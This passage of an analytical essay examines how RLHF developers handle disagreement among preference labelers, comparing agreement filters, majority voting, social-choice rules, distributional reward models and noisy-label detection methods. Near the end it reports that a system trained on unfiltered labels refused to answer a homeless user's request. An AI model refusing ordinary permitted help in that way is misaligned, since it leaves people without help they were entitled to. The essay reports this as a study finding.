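A split is also weak evidence of how divided people are. A panel of three splits 72 percent of the time on a pair that divides people 60 to 40, and 27 percent of the time when 90 percent of people agree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels with three labelers per post, acknowledges this problem. With so few labels, it cannot distinguish a labeler who has a different threshold for hate speech from one who misread the post.

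### Why labelers disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement between labelers in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four labelers each. The makers of HelpSteer2 helped them recover its individual ratings, including those for pairs left out of the public version because of high disagreement. They counted a pair as diverging if labelers disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them saw at most a slight difference. By this measure, labelers diverged on 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2.

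The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to draw up a list of ten causes. Three of them then classified 50 new pairs from each, with moderate agreement among themselves. One disagreement could have several causes. The most common were:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long or detailed the response was | 38% | 44% |
| How it was formatted | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
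| An error in one of the responses | 14% | 24% |

Labelers disagreed about two responses to a user who asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response has 356 words and the other has 53. They also disagreed when a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" and one response described the database software while the other acted it out. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt influence more than 75 percent of the disagreements, and that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than labeler errors.

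The study shows only that most disagreements have a possible sensible explanation, so a developer cannot assume that the minority erred. The researchers inferred the causes from the responses and did not ask the labelers for their reasons. If a labeler had clicked at random on the necklace pair, the researchers could still have attributed the disagreement to length. Agreement in MultiPref was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.268, so some of the work may have been careless. Labeling mistakes are probably more likely where a response contains an error, because one labeler may have missed it, though she may also have noticed it and thought it unimportant.

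A developer can separate carelessness from disagreement by looking at how a labeler behaves across the whole job. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people in the United States judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The researchers removed 19 people for poor work, such as spending suspiciously little time or giving every conversation the same label, and kept the rest however often they disagreed with others. With labels from the remaining 104 people on each conversation, the margin of error on a 60 to 40 split is about 10 percentage points, small enough to distinguish it clearly from a 90 to 10 split.

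The researchers balanced the pool by age and ethnicity to see whether groups differ. Measured by the share who chose the most popular answer, white labelers agreed with one another more than other groups did, and multiracial labelers agreed less. By another measure, Latino labelers agreed most. A unanimity rule applied within each group would therefore remove more conversations for some groups than for others, even after careless labelers had been excluded.

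Some disagreements arise because both responses are good enough. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge three responses to each of 107 prompts, only on whether each response was acceptable. For 79 percent of the prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to two or more of the three people who judged them. A developer who kept only the top response to each of these prompts would have discarded at least one other acceptable response. The paper's example is the year of Malaysia's independence, which may be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

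Chua and colleagues found that 79 percent of prompts had two or more responses with majority support, and they read this as a sign of coexisting cultural and historical viewpoints. But participants accepted 65 percent of all responses. If each had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more such responses. The 79 percent therefore shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but it is not separate evidence of cultural differences. The paper's evidence for those differences comes from participants' written reasons. When two answers are both acceptable, forcing people to pick one will produce disagreement even if nobody feels strongly.

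Labelers may also have answered different questions. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeler's identity or the question the labeler was asked. In Anthropic's data from 2022, some labelers compared responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. When a developer mixes the two sets, a refusal to answer a dangerous question wins on harmlessness and may lose on helpfulness, though nobody made a mistake.

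### One person's conflict and a conflict between people

In that framework, a labeler who changes her mind and two labelers who disagree produce the same kind of inconsistent data. Welfare economists distinguish the two cases. The unambiguous choice relation concerns one person's choices, and if those choices conflict, that person may be able to settle the conflict by looking at the options again.

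Ghafouri and colleagues found conflicts of this kind in PRISM, a dataset of ratings by people from many countries. In 44 cases, the same person rated the same response by the same model to the same prompt on different occasions and gave scores 15 to 90 points apart. They searched only for gaps of at least 15 points, so the count does not show how common such conflicts are, but each case could be checked for a misreading.

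If Norma prefers apples and Norman prefers pears, neither is being inconsistent, and further reflection may not lead them to agree. Social choice theory studies how to combine such judgments. Disagreement may still prompt a developer to check whether the dissenting labeler misread something, but it is not evidence that she did.

A unanimity rule resembles the unambiguous choice relation applied to a group of people, since it ranks A above B only if nobody picks B. But an economist who finds a conflict keeps the pair and reports that it has no ranking. If a developer drops the pair, the reward model still scores both responses, using what it learned from other pairs. The developer also applies the rule to panels of three, which will often be unanimous about a pair that divides the population. An economist who had seen the whole population's choices would not have ranked that pair.

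Majority voting resembles the rule that follows what a person usually chooses. Bernheim and Rangel rejected that rule partly because the frequency of a choice depends on how often one samples each frame. Similarly, a developer can change the majority by hiring more people from one group. But counting people has a justification that counting frames lacks, because each person has a claim to be heard. That justification holds only if the panel represents the people the system will affect. Even then, it supports majority voting as a fair way to decide and gives no reason to think the minority was mistaken.

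Nor does fairness single out one way of counting. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* gives an example with 23 voters and three options:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

In one example, each voter's preferences are consistent, but majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Three well-known voting rules elect three different winners. If a developer replaced the labels on each pair with the majority's choice, A, B and C would get equal Bradley–Terry scores, as they would in any such cycle.

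If he trained on every label instead, C would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled labels ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others. The reason is visible in the condition for the best fit. With equally many labels on every pair, the scores $\hat u$ satisfy

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(\hat u(a) - \hat u(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

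for each response $a$. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$, and it rises with the score of $a$. A response that wins more often on average must therefore get a higher score. In the example, C wins 54 percent of its comparisons on average, B 52 percent and A 43 percent. A developer who keeps all the labels has thus still chosen a voting rule, whether or not he knows it.

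Dropping labels without agreement takes no account of how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from wealthy families. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each of the 20 percent who are poor and −1 point to everyone else, because it annoys them. Its average value is positive, at $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$, but 80 percent of the labels are against including it. If the developer kept only unanimous labels from panels of three, that share would rise to 98 percent.

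Dropping the filter does not solve this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited labels. They also warn that giving more weight to intense preferences could be dangerous if it let the people with the most extreme views get their way.

### The case for filtering

The best evidence for agreement filters comes from an experiment in HelpSteer2-Preference. NVIDIA's researchers trained a reward model on the filtered data, and it scored 93.7 on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each contain a better and a worse response. The score fell to 92.7 when they put back the pairs whose labels were widely spread, and to 92.3 when they also used all the labels on each pair instead of the closest three. OpenAI had generally found the opposite with its summarization data, so the benefit is not universal.

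Every task on RewardBench has a fixed winner, so a reward model cannot score higher by recognizing that people are divided. The researchers used RewardBench scores to choose which saved version of each model to report, and they did not test restoring the 22 percent of pairs that had averaged to zero. The 1.4-point gain shows that the filter helps a model identify the response that the benchmark's makers consider better.

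Random mistakes matter less for this purpose than one might expect. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30 percent of the labels in four datasets at random. Their reward models kept between 79 and 95 percent of their peak accuracy, but the predicted probabilities moved toward one half. The formula for a random flip explains why. If a share $p$ of labels favor A and a share $\varepsilon$ of all labels are flipped, the new share is

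$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p).$$

If each label is flipped with probability $\varepsilon = 0.3$, A's share of the labels falls from 90 percent to 66 percent. A still leads, but the gap between the scores falls from 2.20 to 0.66. Random errors shrink the gaps between scores and agreement filters widen them, so a filter can correct for careless labeling. But when labelers disagree because their tastes differ, a filter widens gaps that were already right. Random flips are also a poor model of misreadings that labelers share.

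Developers also have limited money. Collecting 104 labels on each pair, as in DICES, would have required more than 4 million labels for HelpSteer3's 40,476 pairs. With only three to five labels per pair, developers cannot tell how people divide on any one pair, and they may reasonably prefer to train on the pairs where the answer seems clear. But filtering is an expensive way to find those pairs. If people divide 60 to 40 and each pair gets three labels, developers would pay for almost 11 labels for each pair that passes a unanimity rule.

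Labelers often disagree about refusals, but a developer may still need one policy so that the assistant doesn't refuse a request one day and answer it the next. The developer can choose a policy without treating people who would have chosen differently as mistaken. If the developer writes the policy down and asks labelers to apply it, departures from it are easier to identify as errors. The assistant could also ask users what they meant or present several answers. The paper on social choice mentions voting rules that select a small set of answers, which the assistant could list together.

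Dropping items that labelers disagree on is easier to justify in tests than in training. Zhang and colleagues examined benchmarks in which an AI model judges the responses, and found that the judge picked a winner about as often on the divisive pairs in MultiPref as on those where labelers agreed (74 and 73 percent). In another test, on prompts with several possible meanings, responses that covered several meanings averaged 8.5 out of 10, and responses that asked for clarification averaged 6.9. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks so that they do not penalize a system for a reasonable policy. The benchmark then does not score how a system handles those prompts. Removing training labels has a different effect, because the system's behavior on those prompts then depends on what the reward model learned from other data.

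### Training on the disagreement

The simplest alternative is to train on every label. In a plain tally, this keeps the gap at 0.41 for a pair that divides people 60 to 40. But a reward model must also score pairs that nobody has labeled. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on either the majority labels or all the labels in MultiPref, then tested them on new pairs. Where labelers agreed, the model trained on majority labels gave the favored response a 79 percent chance on average, and the one trained on all labels gave it 67 percent. Training on all labels lowered the predicted probabilities, but the model still predicted about as strong a preference on divisive pairs as on agreed ones.

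A distributional reward model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In the version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response, and the chance that a labeler prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. If 60 percent prefer A, the fraction in brackets is about 0.25. That could mean a small difference in means with little disagreement or a large difference with a lot of it, and no number of simple comparisons of A and B can distinguish the two. The model has to learn the spread from how each response, or others like it, fares against different opponents.

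Zhang and colleagues used the strength of each preference as additional information. Their model treats a difference in scores below 0.5 as a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. When the average difference is zero and the standard deviation is 0.2, the model predicts that 99 percent of labelers will report a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, only 20 percent will, while 45 percent will report a significant preference, split evenly between the two responses. The vote splits evenly both when two responses are nearly equal and when they are divisive, but the strengths distinguish the two cases. A labeling form without a tie option, like NVIDIA's, loses part of that information before any labels are filtered.

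The researchers compared how well the models predict which response a labeler prefers and how well they detect divisive pairs. The detection score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair that labelers agreed on, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Detection, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
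|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and spread, method of Siththaranjan and colleagues | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and spread, method of Zhang and colleagues | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Probabilities of the five grades | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

The better distributional models can therefore keep the disagreement with little or no loss of accuracy. But they are only modestly good at detecting it. With a detection score of 0.62, a developer deciding which pairs to handle separately would miss many divisive pairs and flag many others. The earlier method was much less accurate here than in its own tests on Anthropic's data, where it predicted 68 percent of helpfulness labels, about the same as an ordinary reward model. The difference may be due to the datasets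 as much as the method.

In those tests, Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried using the spread to improve safety. They took jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one. An ordinary model trained on the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels did so for 25 percent of the prompts. They then scored each response by the low end of its range, which lowered the scores of responses on which the two kinds of label conflicted. With the best version, the rate fell to 13 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68 to 66 percent. This gain came from the conflict between the labels, so a filter that removed one side would also have removed the sign that a response might be harmful.

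A narrower approach is to decide in advance which disagreements to keep. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats labels that contradict the recorded preference as errors and removes them, then models the remaining disagreements as real differences in judgment. If one labeler rates the preferred response good and the other response normal, and a second labeler rates them good and bad, both labels stay. The method keeps disagreement about how much better a response is, but not about which one is better, where most conflicts of value would appear.

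*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) reverses the agreement filter. To train a reward model for a minority group, it keeps only the group's labels that conflict with a reward model trained on general preferences, on the theory that the others contain nothing specific to the group. Between a third and a half of the data remains. But careless labels are also likely to conflict with the general model. If 70 percent of a group's labels match the general model, 20 percent reflect a real difference, and 10 percent are mistakes, then a third of the labels left after filtering are mistakes.

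## Can a trained model tell which labels are wrong?

An agreement filter needs several labels on each pair, so it doesn't work for a developer who pays for only one, as OpenAI usually did for its summaries. She can instead train a reward model on many thousands of labels, use it to score both responses in every pair, and look for labels that contradict the scores. She can then delete those labels, flip them to favor the other response, or give them less weight.

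### Ten reward models and one dataset

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 comparisons. They set aside a tenth of the labels for checking results and trained ten reward models on the rest. The ten models started from the same language model and received the same labels in different orders. For each label $i$, the researchers subtracted the score of the rejected response $l_i$ from the score of the chosen response $w_i$ and averaged this gap over the ten models:

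$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big(r_m(w_i) - r_m(l_i)\big).$$

The mean gap was negative for about 25 percent of the training labels, meaning that the models, on average, gave the higher score to the response the labeler had rejected. Training on a label pushes its own gap upward, so other labels must have outweighed the ones with negative gaps.

The researchers then computed mean gaps for the labels they had set aside, sorted them into groups of 500, and asked GPT-4 to judge the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the labeler on 96 percent of pairs in the group with the highest gaps, 54 percent where the gap was close to zero, and 16 percent in the group with the lowest gaps. That lowest group contains about 3 percent of the labels set aside, so the 16 percent figure does not apply to all labels with negative gaps.

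In another experiment, the researchers sorted the training labels by mean gap, divided them into tenths, and trained a new reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing at predicting held-out labels. Those trained on the next two tenths were close to guessing, and the other six did much better. When the researchers flipped the labels in the two lowest tenths and trained again, accuracy improved. They concluded that the mean gap can identify incorrect preferences efficiently.

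### The study question

One of their examples of an incorrect preference is a labeler's choice between two answers to "How do you study for a test efficiently?" She appears to have rejected the answer with concrete advice, such as breaking the material into parts, reviewing it every day and resting well, and chosen one that does little more than agree that studying is hard. The mean gap was −5.86, and the gap varied little across the ten models.

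The score gives sensible results for some other pairs. When a user asked for a singer's home address, the labeler preferred a refusal to an answer that gave an address, and the mean gap was 9.16. When a user wanted help with a running routine, both responses only asked what kind of running or program the user had in mind, and the gap was 0.003.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of −5.86 means about one labeler in 350 would make the same choice. That figure is probably too extreme, because reward models are often overconfident. On one dataset, Shen and colleagues found an average distance of 0.18 between a reward model's predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies. The distance fell to 0.09 when they flipped 30 percent of the training labels at random, which pushed the predictions toward one half.

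The labeler may have confused the two answers or clicked the wrong one, which would be a mistake in Bernheim's sense if she would otherwise have chosen differently. But even if her choice is rare, she may have had a reason for it. She may have wanted a friendly reply that kept the conversation going, or found the study tips too obvious to be useful. Anthropic let labelers interpret "helpful" for themselves, so the developer can't say she broke the instructions.

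The score cannot replace asking her, because it would be −5.86 whether she misclicked or meant it.

Flipping her label goes further than deleting it, because it records that she preferred the answer she rejected. Evidence that she misunderstood would not by itself justify flipping the label. In the lottery experiments, subjects who had filled in a table wrongly still chose the larger sum 65 percent of the time in the risk-free tasks. Flipping all their choices in those tasks would have raised their error rate from 35 to 65 percent.

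### The same results without any mistakes

Even if nobody in a population misread anything, people could divide 75 to 25 on every pair because their tastes differ. If each pair got one label, a reward model that learned the population's preferences perfectly would favor the majority's response in every pair, so 25 percent of the labels would have a negative gap, as in Anthropic's data. Two people drawn at random would agree on $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5$ percent of pairs, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with its labelers on about 63 percent.

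The flipping experiment would also give the same result. A model trained only on the minority's labels would learn to prefer what the minority prefers, and it would match 25 percent of the labels set aside. After flipping, it would match 75 percent. GPT-4 would reject the flagged labels too, if it usually agreed with the majority.

Anthropic's labelers certainly made some mistakes, and people don't divide 75 to 25 on every pair. But a different population, in which every pair has a right answer and each labeler finds it 75 percent of the time, would produce the same figures, so the three results don't show how many of the flagged labels are errors. The dataset also mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, and some labels may have negative gaps because the labeler was answering the less common of the two questions.

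### Two newer filters

A reward model that selects its own training data keeps the labels that fit its current errors, trains on them, and makes the same errors with more confidence. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this weakness in *Two Minds Better Than One* and address it by training two reward models side by side, with each selecting data for the other.

For each small batch, each of the two models computes the Bradley–Terry penalty on every label and selects the 80 percent with the lowest penalties. Each model then trains on the other's selection. Before each pass through the data, the researchers also order the pairs from the widest score gap to the narrowest, so that both models learn easy distinctions first and neither falls far behind.

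Zhang and colleagues trained models on Anthropic's labels without adding any errors and tested them on RewardBench. An ordinary reward model scored 66.5, and the better model of a pair scored 77.6. A single model that reviewed its own selections did worse than the pair.

Two models trained on the same labels are not independent checks on each other. Two copies of one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen, reached an accuracy of 86.2, while Qwen paired with a slightly larger model from another family, Llama, reached 85.1. If accuracy depended on a second opinion from a different source, the mixed pair would be expected to do better. The exchange probably protects each model more from accidents in its own training than from errors both learned from the labels.

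*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, by Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), uses similar responses as the check on a label. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving goods from one set of places to another at the lowest cost. Here, the labeled responses are on one side and the reward model's predictions for the same responses are on the other. The cost of matching labeled response $i$ with prediction $j$ is

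$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j).$$

The first term measures how different the two texts are, using a list of numbers $z$ that a language model computes for each text. The second is a penalty for the difference between the label $r_i$ and the prediction $\hat r_j$. The sum of the two terms is small if the texts are similar and the prediction agrees with the label. If a label contradicts the predictions for its own response and for all similar ones, the sum is large for every match. The algorithm only has to match a set share of the data, so it leaves out the labels whose matches have the largest sums, and they do not affect that training step. If the developer estimates that 6 percent of the labels are wrong, she sets the share to 94 percent.

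This works only if similar texts deserve similar scores. Two answers about a child's medicine might be identical except that one gives a dose of 5 milliliters and the other 50. A labeler who notices the difference would give them opposite labels, and the algorithm might discard a correct label. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when errors are systematic.

### What do the noise estimates measure?

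Pan and colleagues define a label as noisy when it differs from the response's true preference value. Nobody can observe that value, so they estimate the share of noisy labels with Cleanlab, a program that compares labels with the predictions of a trained classifier and flags those that look wrong. The estimates vary enormously:

| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Labels examined | Share flagged |
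|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| Anthropic's dataset | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

These differences probably don't mean that Anthropic's labelers were 27 times as careless as those behind PKU-SafeRLHF. The three datasets with low estimates contain grades, such as a helpfulness score from 0 to 4 or a severity level from 0 to 3. The other two record which of two responses won. The method evaluates each response separately, and the 321,600 labels examined are nearly twice the number of comparisons in Anthropic's dataset, which suggests that the researchers counted every winner as good and every loser as bad. A good answer that lost to a better one would then be labeled "bad". A classifier's predictions would contradict many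 such labels even if the labelers had made every comparison correctly.

The accuracy of reward models provides a check on the 39 percent figure. If a random 39 percent of the labels were wrong, a model that always chose the correct answer would match only 61 percent of new labels from the same source. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary reward model matched 68 percent of the test labels in Anthropic's dataset, and their peer-reviewed model matched 72 percent. Either far fewer than 39 percent of the labels are wrong, or the errors follow a pattern that a model can learn from the text.

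The methods give three different shares of suspect labels for Anthropic's dataset alone. Wang and colleagues found 25 percent, Cleanlab flagged 39 percent, and Zhang and colleagues discarded 20 percent of every batch, a share they chose rather than estimated. Zhang and colleagues also write that roughly 20 to 30 percent of the dataset's preferences are noisy. They apparently base this on the 25 percent with negative gaps, and so treat labels that ten models contradicted as wrong.

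### Why errors added at random are easy to find

Since nobody knows which real labels are wrong, researchers usually test a filter by adding errors themselves. They take a dataset, treat its labels as correct, flip some of them, and see whether a model trained on the filtered data performs as well as one trained on the original.

Shen and colleagues' worst-affected reward model kept only 79 percent of its peak accuracy when 30 percent of the labels were flipped, although they report that reward models hold up until 30 to 40 percent are flipped. If that model's peak accuracy was 70 percent, it fell to 55 percent, and guessing gives 50 percent. Zhang and colleagues also saw steady losses. Averaged over five tests, their ordinary reward models were right 72.6 percent of the time with the original labels, 67.8 percent with 20 percent of labels flipped, and 62.8 percent with 40 percent flipped.

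Randomly flipping fewer than half the labels narrows the gaps between scores but leaves the same response ahead, so the flipped labels contradict the rest. Because the filter looks for such contradictions, a test with random flips almost guarantees that it will find some of the flipped labels.

How many of the contrary labels are errors depends on how often labelers make errors and how much they honestly disagree. Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer response A, and each label is flipped with probability $\varepsilon$. A label for B is either a flipped A or an honest B, and the share that are flipped is

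$$\frac{\varepsilon p}{\varepsilon p + (1-\varepsilon)(1-p)}.$$

| Share who prefer A | 5% of labels flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 14% | 43% | 67% |
| 90% | 32% | 69% | 86% |
| 99% | 84% | 96% | 99% |

An experiment that flips 40 percent of the labels belongs in the last column, where most contrary labels are errors. A developer with well-trained labelers might be in the first column, where filtering a pair that divides people 75 to 25 would delete about six honest labels for every error. A filter that does well in the experiment may therefore do mostly harm on her data, and she can't tell which column she is in without already knowing how many labels are wrong.

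Random flips also leave out the errors that labelers share. Suppose the longer response is worse in 1,000 pairs, but 70 percent of labelers skim both and pick the longer one, while the rest read carefully and pick the better one. A reward model trained on these labels learns to favor length, so it flags the 300 correct labels and accepts the 700 wrong ones. Deleting the flagged labels leaves only wrong labels, and flipping them makes all 1,000 wrong.

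Pan and colleagues tested their filter on the three datasets with the lowest noise estimates, because they needed labels they could treat as correct. They converted the grades to "good" or "bad" and flipped some of the training labels. Their method had the smallest squared error on all three datasets. On HelpSteer its error was 0.063, compared with 0.083 for ordinary training and 0.066 for the best rival method. These results are good evidence that the method recovers from artificial flips, but they don't show how it would do on Anthropic's dataset or Stanford's, where it would discard 39 percent and 48 percent of the labels, respectively.

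### Counting suspect labels for less

A developer can also keep every label and reduce the influence of those that conflict with the model. Christiano and colleagues did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), an early project in which people compared short video clips of simulated robots and computer games. They assumed a labeler answers at random 10 percent of the time, because people sometimes err however large the difference between two clips, whereas the ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts that the chance of error falls toward zero as the difference grows.

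With this assumption, the probability of a label for A over B, when A's score is higher by $g$, becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = 0.9\,\sigma(g) + 0.05.$$

The labeler judges the responses nine times out of ten. Otherwise she guesses, and half of those guesses land on A.

Now suppose the model scores A higher than B by 5, and a labeler picks B. In the ordinary model, her label pulls the gap down with a force of $\sigma(5) = 0.99$, nearly the maximum of 1. Under the random-answer assumption, the force is

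$$\sigma(5) \times \frac{0.9\,\sigma(-5)}{0.9\,\sigma(-5) + 0.05} = 0.99 \times \frac{0.006}{0.056} \approx 0.11.$$

The fraction is the probability that she judged the responses rather than guessed, given that she picked B. She would judge and pick B only 0.6 percent of the time, but guess and pick B 5 percent of the time, so the formula gives an 89 percent chance that she guessed. A label loses much less force when the conflict is milder. At a gap of 1, the force falls only from 0.73 to 0.61. The label on the study question, which has a gap of 5.86, would keep a force of 0.05.

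The table compares this with the other ways of treating a label that contradicts the model. A negative number means the label now widens the gap.

| Treatment of the contrary label | Force at a gap of 1 | Force at a gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Smooth it by 10 percent | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Assume 10 percent random answers | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Delete it | 0 | 0 |
| Flip it | −0.27 | −0.01 |

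Wang and colleagues applied label smoothing to labels with negative mean gaps, but smoothing barely weakens a label that strongly conflicts with the trained model's prediction. Flipping a label has the most effect when the conflict is mild, which is also when the evidence of an error is weakest.

The random-answer assumption only modestly changes the gap estimated from the ten comparisons of A and B. With nine labels for A and one for B, the best fit has $0.9\,\sigma(g) + 0.05 = 0.9$, which gives a gap of $\ln 17 \approx 2.83$, compared with 2.20 in the ordinary model. On a pair that divides people 60 to 40, the gap rises only from 0.41 to 0.45. But if fewer than 5 percent of labelers pick B, the gap grows without limit, because the model can explain all of their labels as guesses, even if they reflect a real preference held by one person in thirty.

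The random-answer assumption also makes a wrong gap harder to correct. Suppose the model has a gap of 5 on pairs that really divide people 60 to 40. In the ordinary model, the labels for B pull the gap back with an average net force of 0.39 per label. Under the random-answer assumption, the average is 0.04, because the wrong gap makes the labels for B look like random answers and so removes most of their influence.

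### Can an independent referee break the circle?

Each of these methods treats a label as suspect when it conflicts with what the model learned from the other labels. Bernheim found the same circularity in the usual definition of a mistake. A developer who started with a different selection of labelers would get a different reward model, which would flag different labels even though no labeler's judgment had become better or worse.

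The best reply is that the filter's decisions can be checked against independent evidence. If people or systems that did not learn from the labels also reject the flagged ones, or if a model trained on the filtered labels predicts new human judgments better than one trained on all the labels, the case against the flagged labels no longer rests on the other labels alone.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge the labels, and it disagreed with the labeler in 84 percent of the lowest-scoring group. They note that GPT-4 agreed with people 91 percent of the time, while people agreed with each other 93 percent of the time. But those comparisons were between the outputs of finished systems. They were probably much easier to judge than the disputed labels, because people agreed on them far more often than Anthropic's researchers agreed with its labelers. OpenAI also trained GPT-4 on human feedback,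 so it may share the majority's tastes, including its bad habits. Pan and colleagues also used an AI system to judge whether their filter led to safer chatbots, and its judgments showed improvements on all three safety tests.

An AI referee is still somewhat useful. After training with smoothed labels and wider margins, one of Wang and colleagues' systems told a homeless user who wanted to live in a Walmart that it was a bad idea, and suggested local organizations that could help. The system trained on the unfiltered labels refused to answer, which few people would prefer. With GPT-4 as the judge, gains like this were clear on harmful prompts but smaller on ordinary requests for help, where tastes probably matter more.

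New human judgments are a better test, but the evidence conflicts. On the human labels that Wang and colleagues had set aside, models trained without flipping or smoothing labels did better than models trained on corrected labels. On GPT-4's labels for the same pairs, the models trained on corrected labels were steadier. Wang and colleagues attribute the first result to the models trained on uncorrected labels overfitting to noise in the data.

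That explanation is hard to accept if the noise is random. A model that memorizes random errors gains nothing when it predicts new labels, because those labels contain different random errors. The advantage must come largely from something the training labels and the new labels have in common, which may be a bad habit the labelers shared or a taste they had. About 20 people supplied some 80 percent of Anthropic's labels, so the habits and tastes of a few individuals would appear in both sets. In either case, the correction removed a real regularity in what these people chose, and GPT-4's disagreement is the main reason to think that regularity was bad.

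Zhang and colleagues found the opposite. With no added errors, their filter raised accuracy on the test labels in Anthropic's dataset from 68 to 72 percent. Among other differences between the two methods, one flips or smooths labels while the other leaves them out, and the peer-reviewed models also benefit from the ordering of the data. But even a clear gain in accuracy would not show that the discarded labels were mistakes. In the population that divides 75 to 25, a model scores highest by always predicting the majority's choice. Removing minority labels can make the majority's view easier to learn, so accuracy on new labels may rise even if every label was sound.

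The gain on RewardBench is stronger evidence because other people wrote those tasks and chose the winners, and the filter raised the score by 11 points without using any of them. Some of the discarded labels must have been training the model to prefer clearly worse responses. This supports using the filter when the aim is to recognize clear errors. It provides little evidence about pairs such as the two friendly replies about running, which would make poor benchmark tasks because neither response is clearly better.

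A developer can also estimate a dataset's noise rate by having some of it relabeled. Zhang and colleagues suggest that experts or a stronger AI system relabel a random 5 percent of the data, which would be about 7,700 pairs for the training labels from Anthropic's dataset. The estimate would count differences in taste as noise, because it would measure how often the new labels disagree with the original ones.

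*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for training simulated robots in which an AI system that can interpret images supplies the first round of labels. The method keeps the labels that fit the reward model, flips those that strongly contradict it, and asks people about some of the labels in between, where the model is least certain. The method needed about half as much human feedback as earlier methods to reach similar or better results on five tasks.

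Flipping a label does little harm in that setting, because an AI system made the original label and flipping it overrules no person's judgment. With human labels, a developer should most want to check the strongest conflicts, since they include both the clearest mistakes and the firmest minority views. Ghosh and colleagues flip those labels without asking anyone.

A calculator or a test can show that a labeler preferred an answer with a wrong sum or a program that doesn't run, regardless of the other labels. But for the study question, a second person's opinion shows only that two people disagree. The developer needs to know whether the first labeler misread something, and the best way to find out is to ask her.

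One test would be to draw 200 labels flagged for strongly negative gaps and 200 with positive gaps from the same labelers. Each labeler would see her pairs again, without being told what she had picked, and answer a question about both responses before choosing. With 200 labels in each group, the margin of error on the share reversed is at most about 7 percentage points. Labelers would reverse some of the unflagged choices too, because people waver. If they reversed 15 percent of those and 60 percent of the flagged ones, the mean gap would be a useful guide to mistakes. If they reversed both equally often, the flagged labels would mostly reflect unusual tastes.

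## What about labelers who pay attention but are misinformed?

If a developer asks labelers to recheck only the labels her reward model flags, they will never revisit a mistake that most of them share, because those labels fit the model. Suppose a user asks for a program that finds the median of a list of numbers. Response A is short and neat. It sorts the list and returns the middle number, which is correct for lists of odd length, but for lists of even length it returns the higher of the two middle numbers instead of their average. Response B is longer and clumsier but always correct. Many labelers would read both, try A on 3, 1 and 2, get 2, and confidently pick A.

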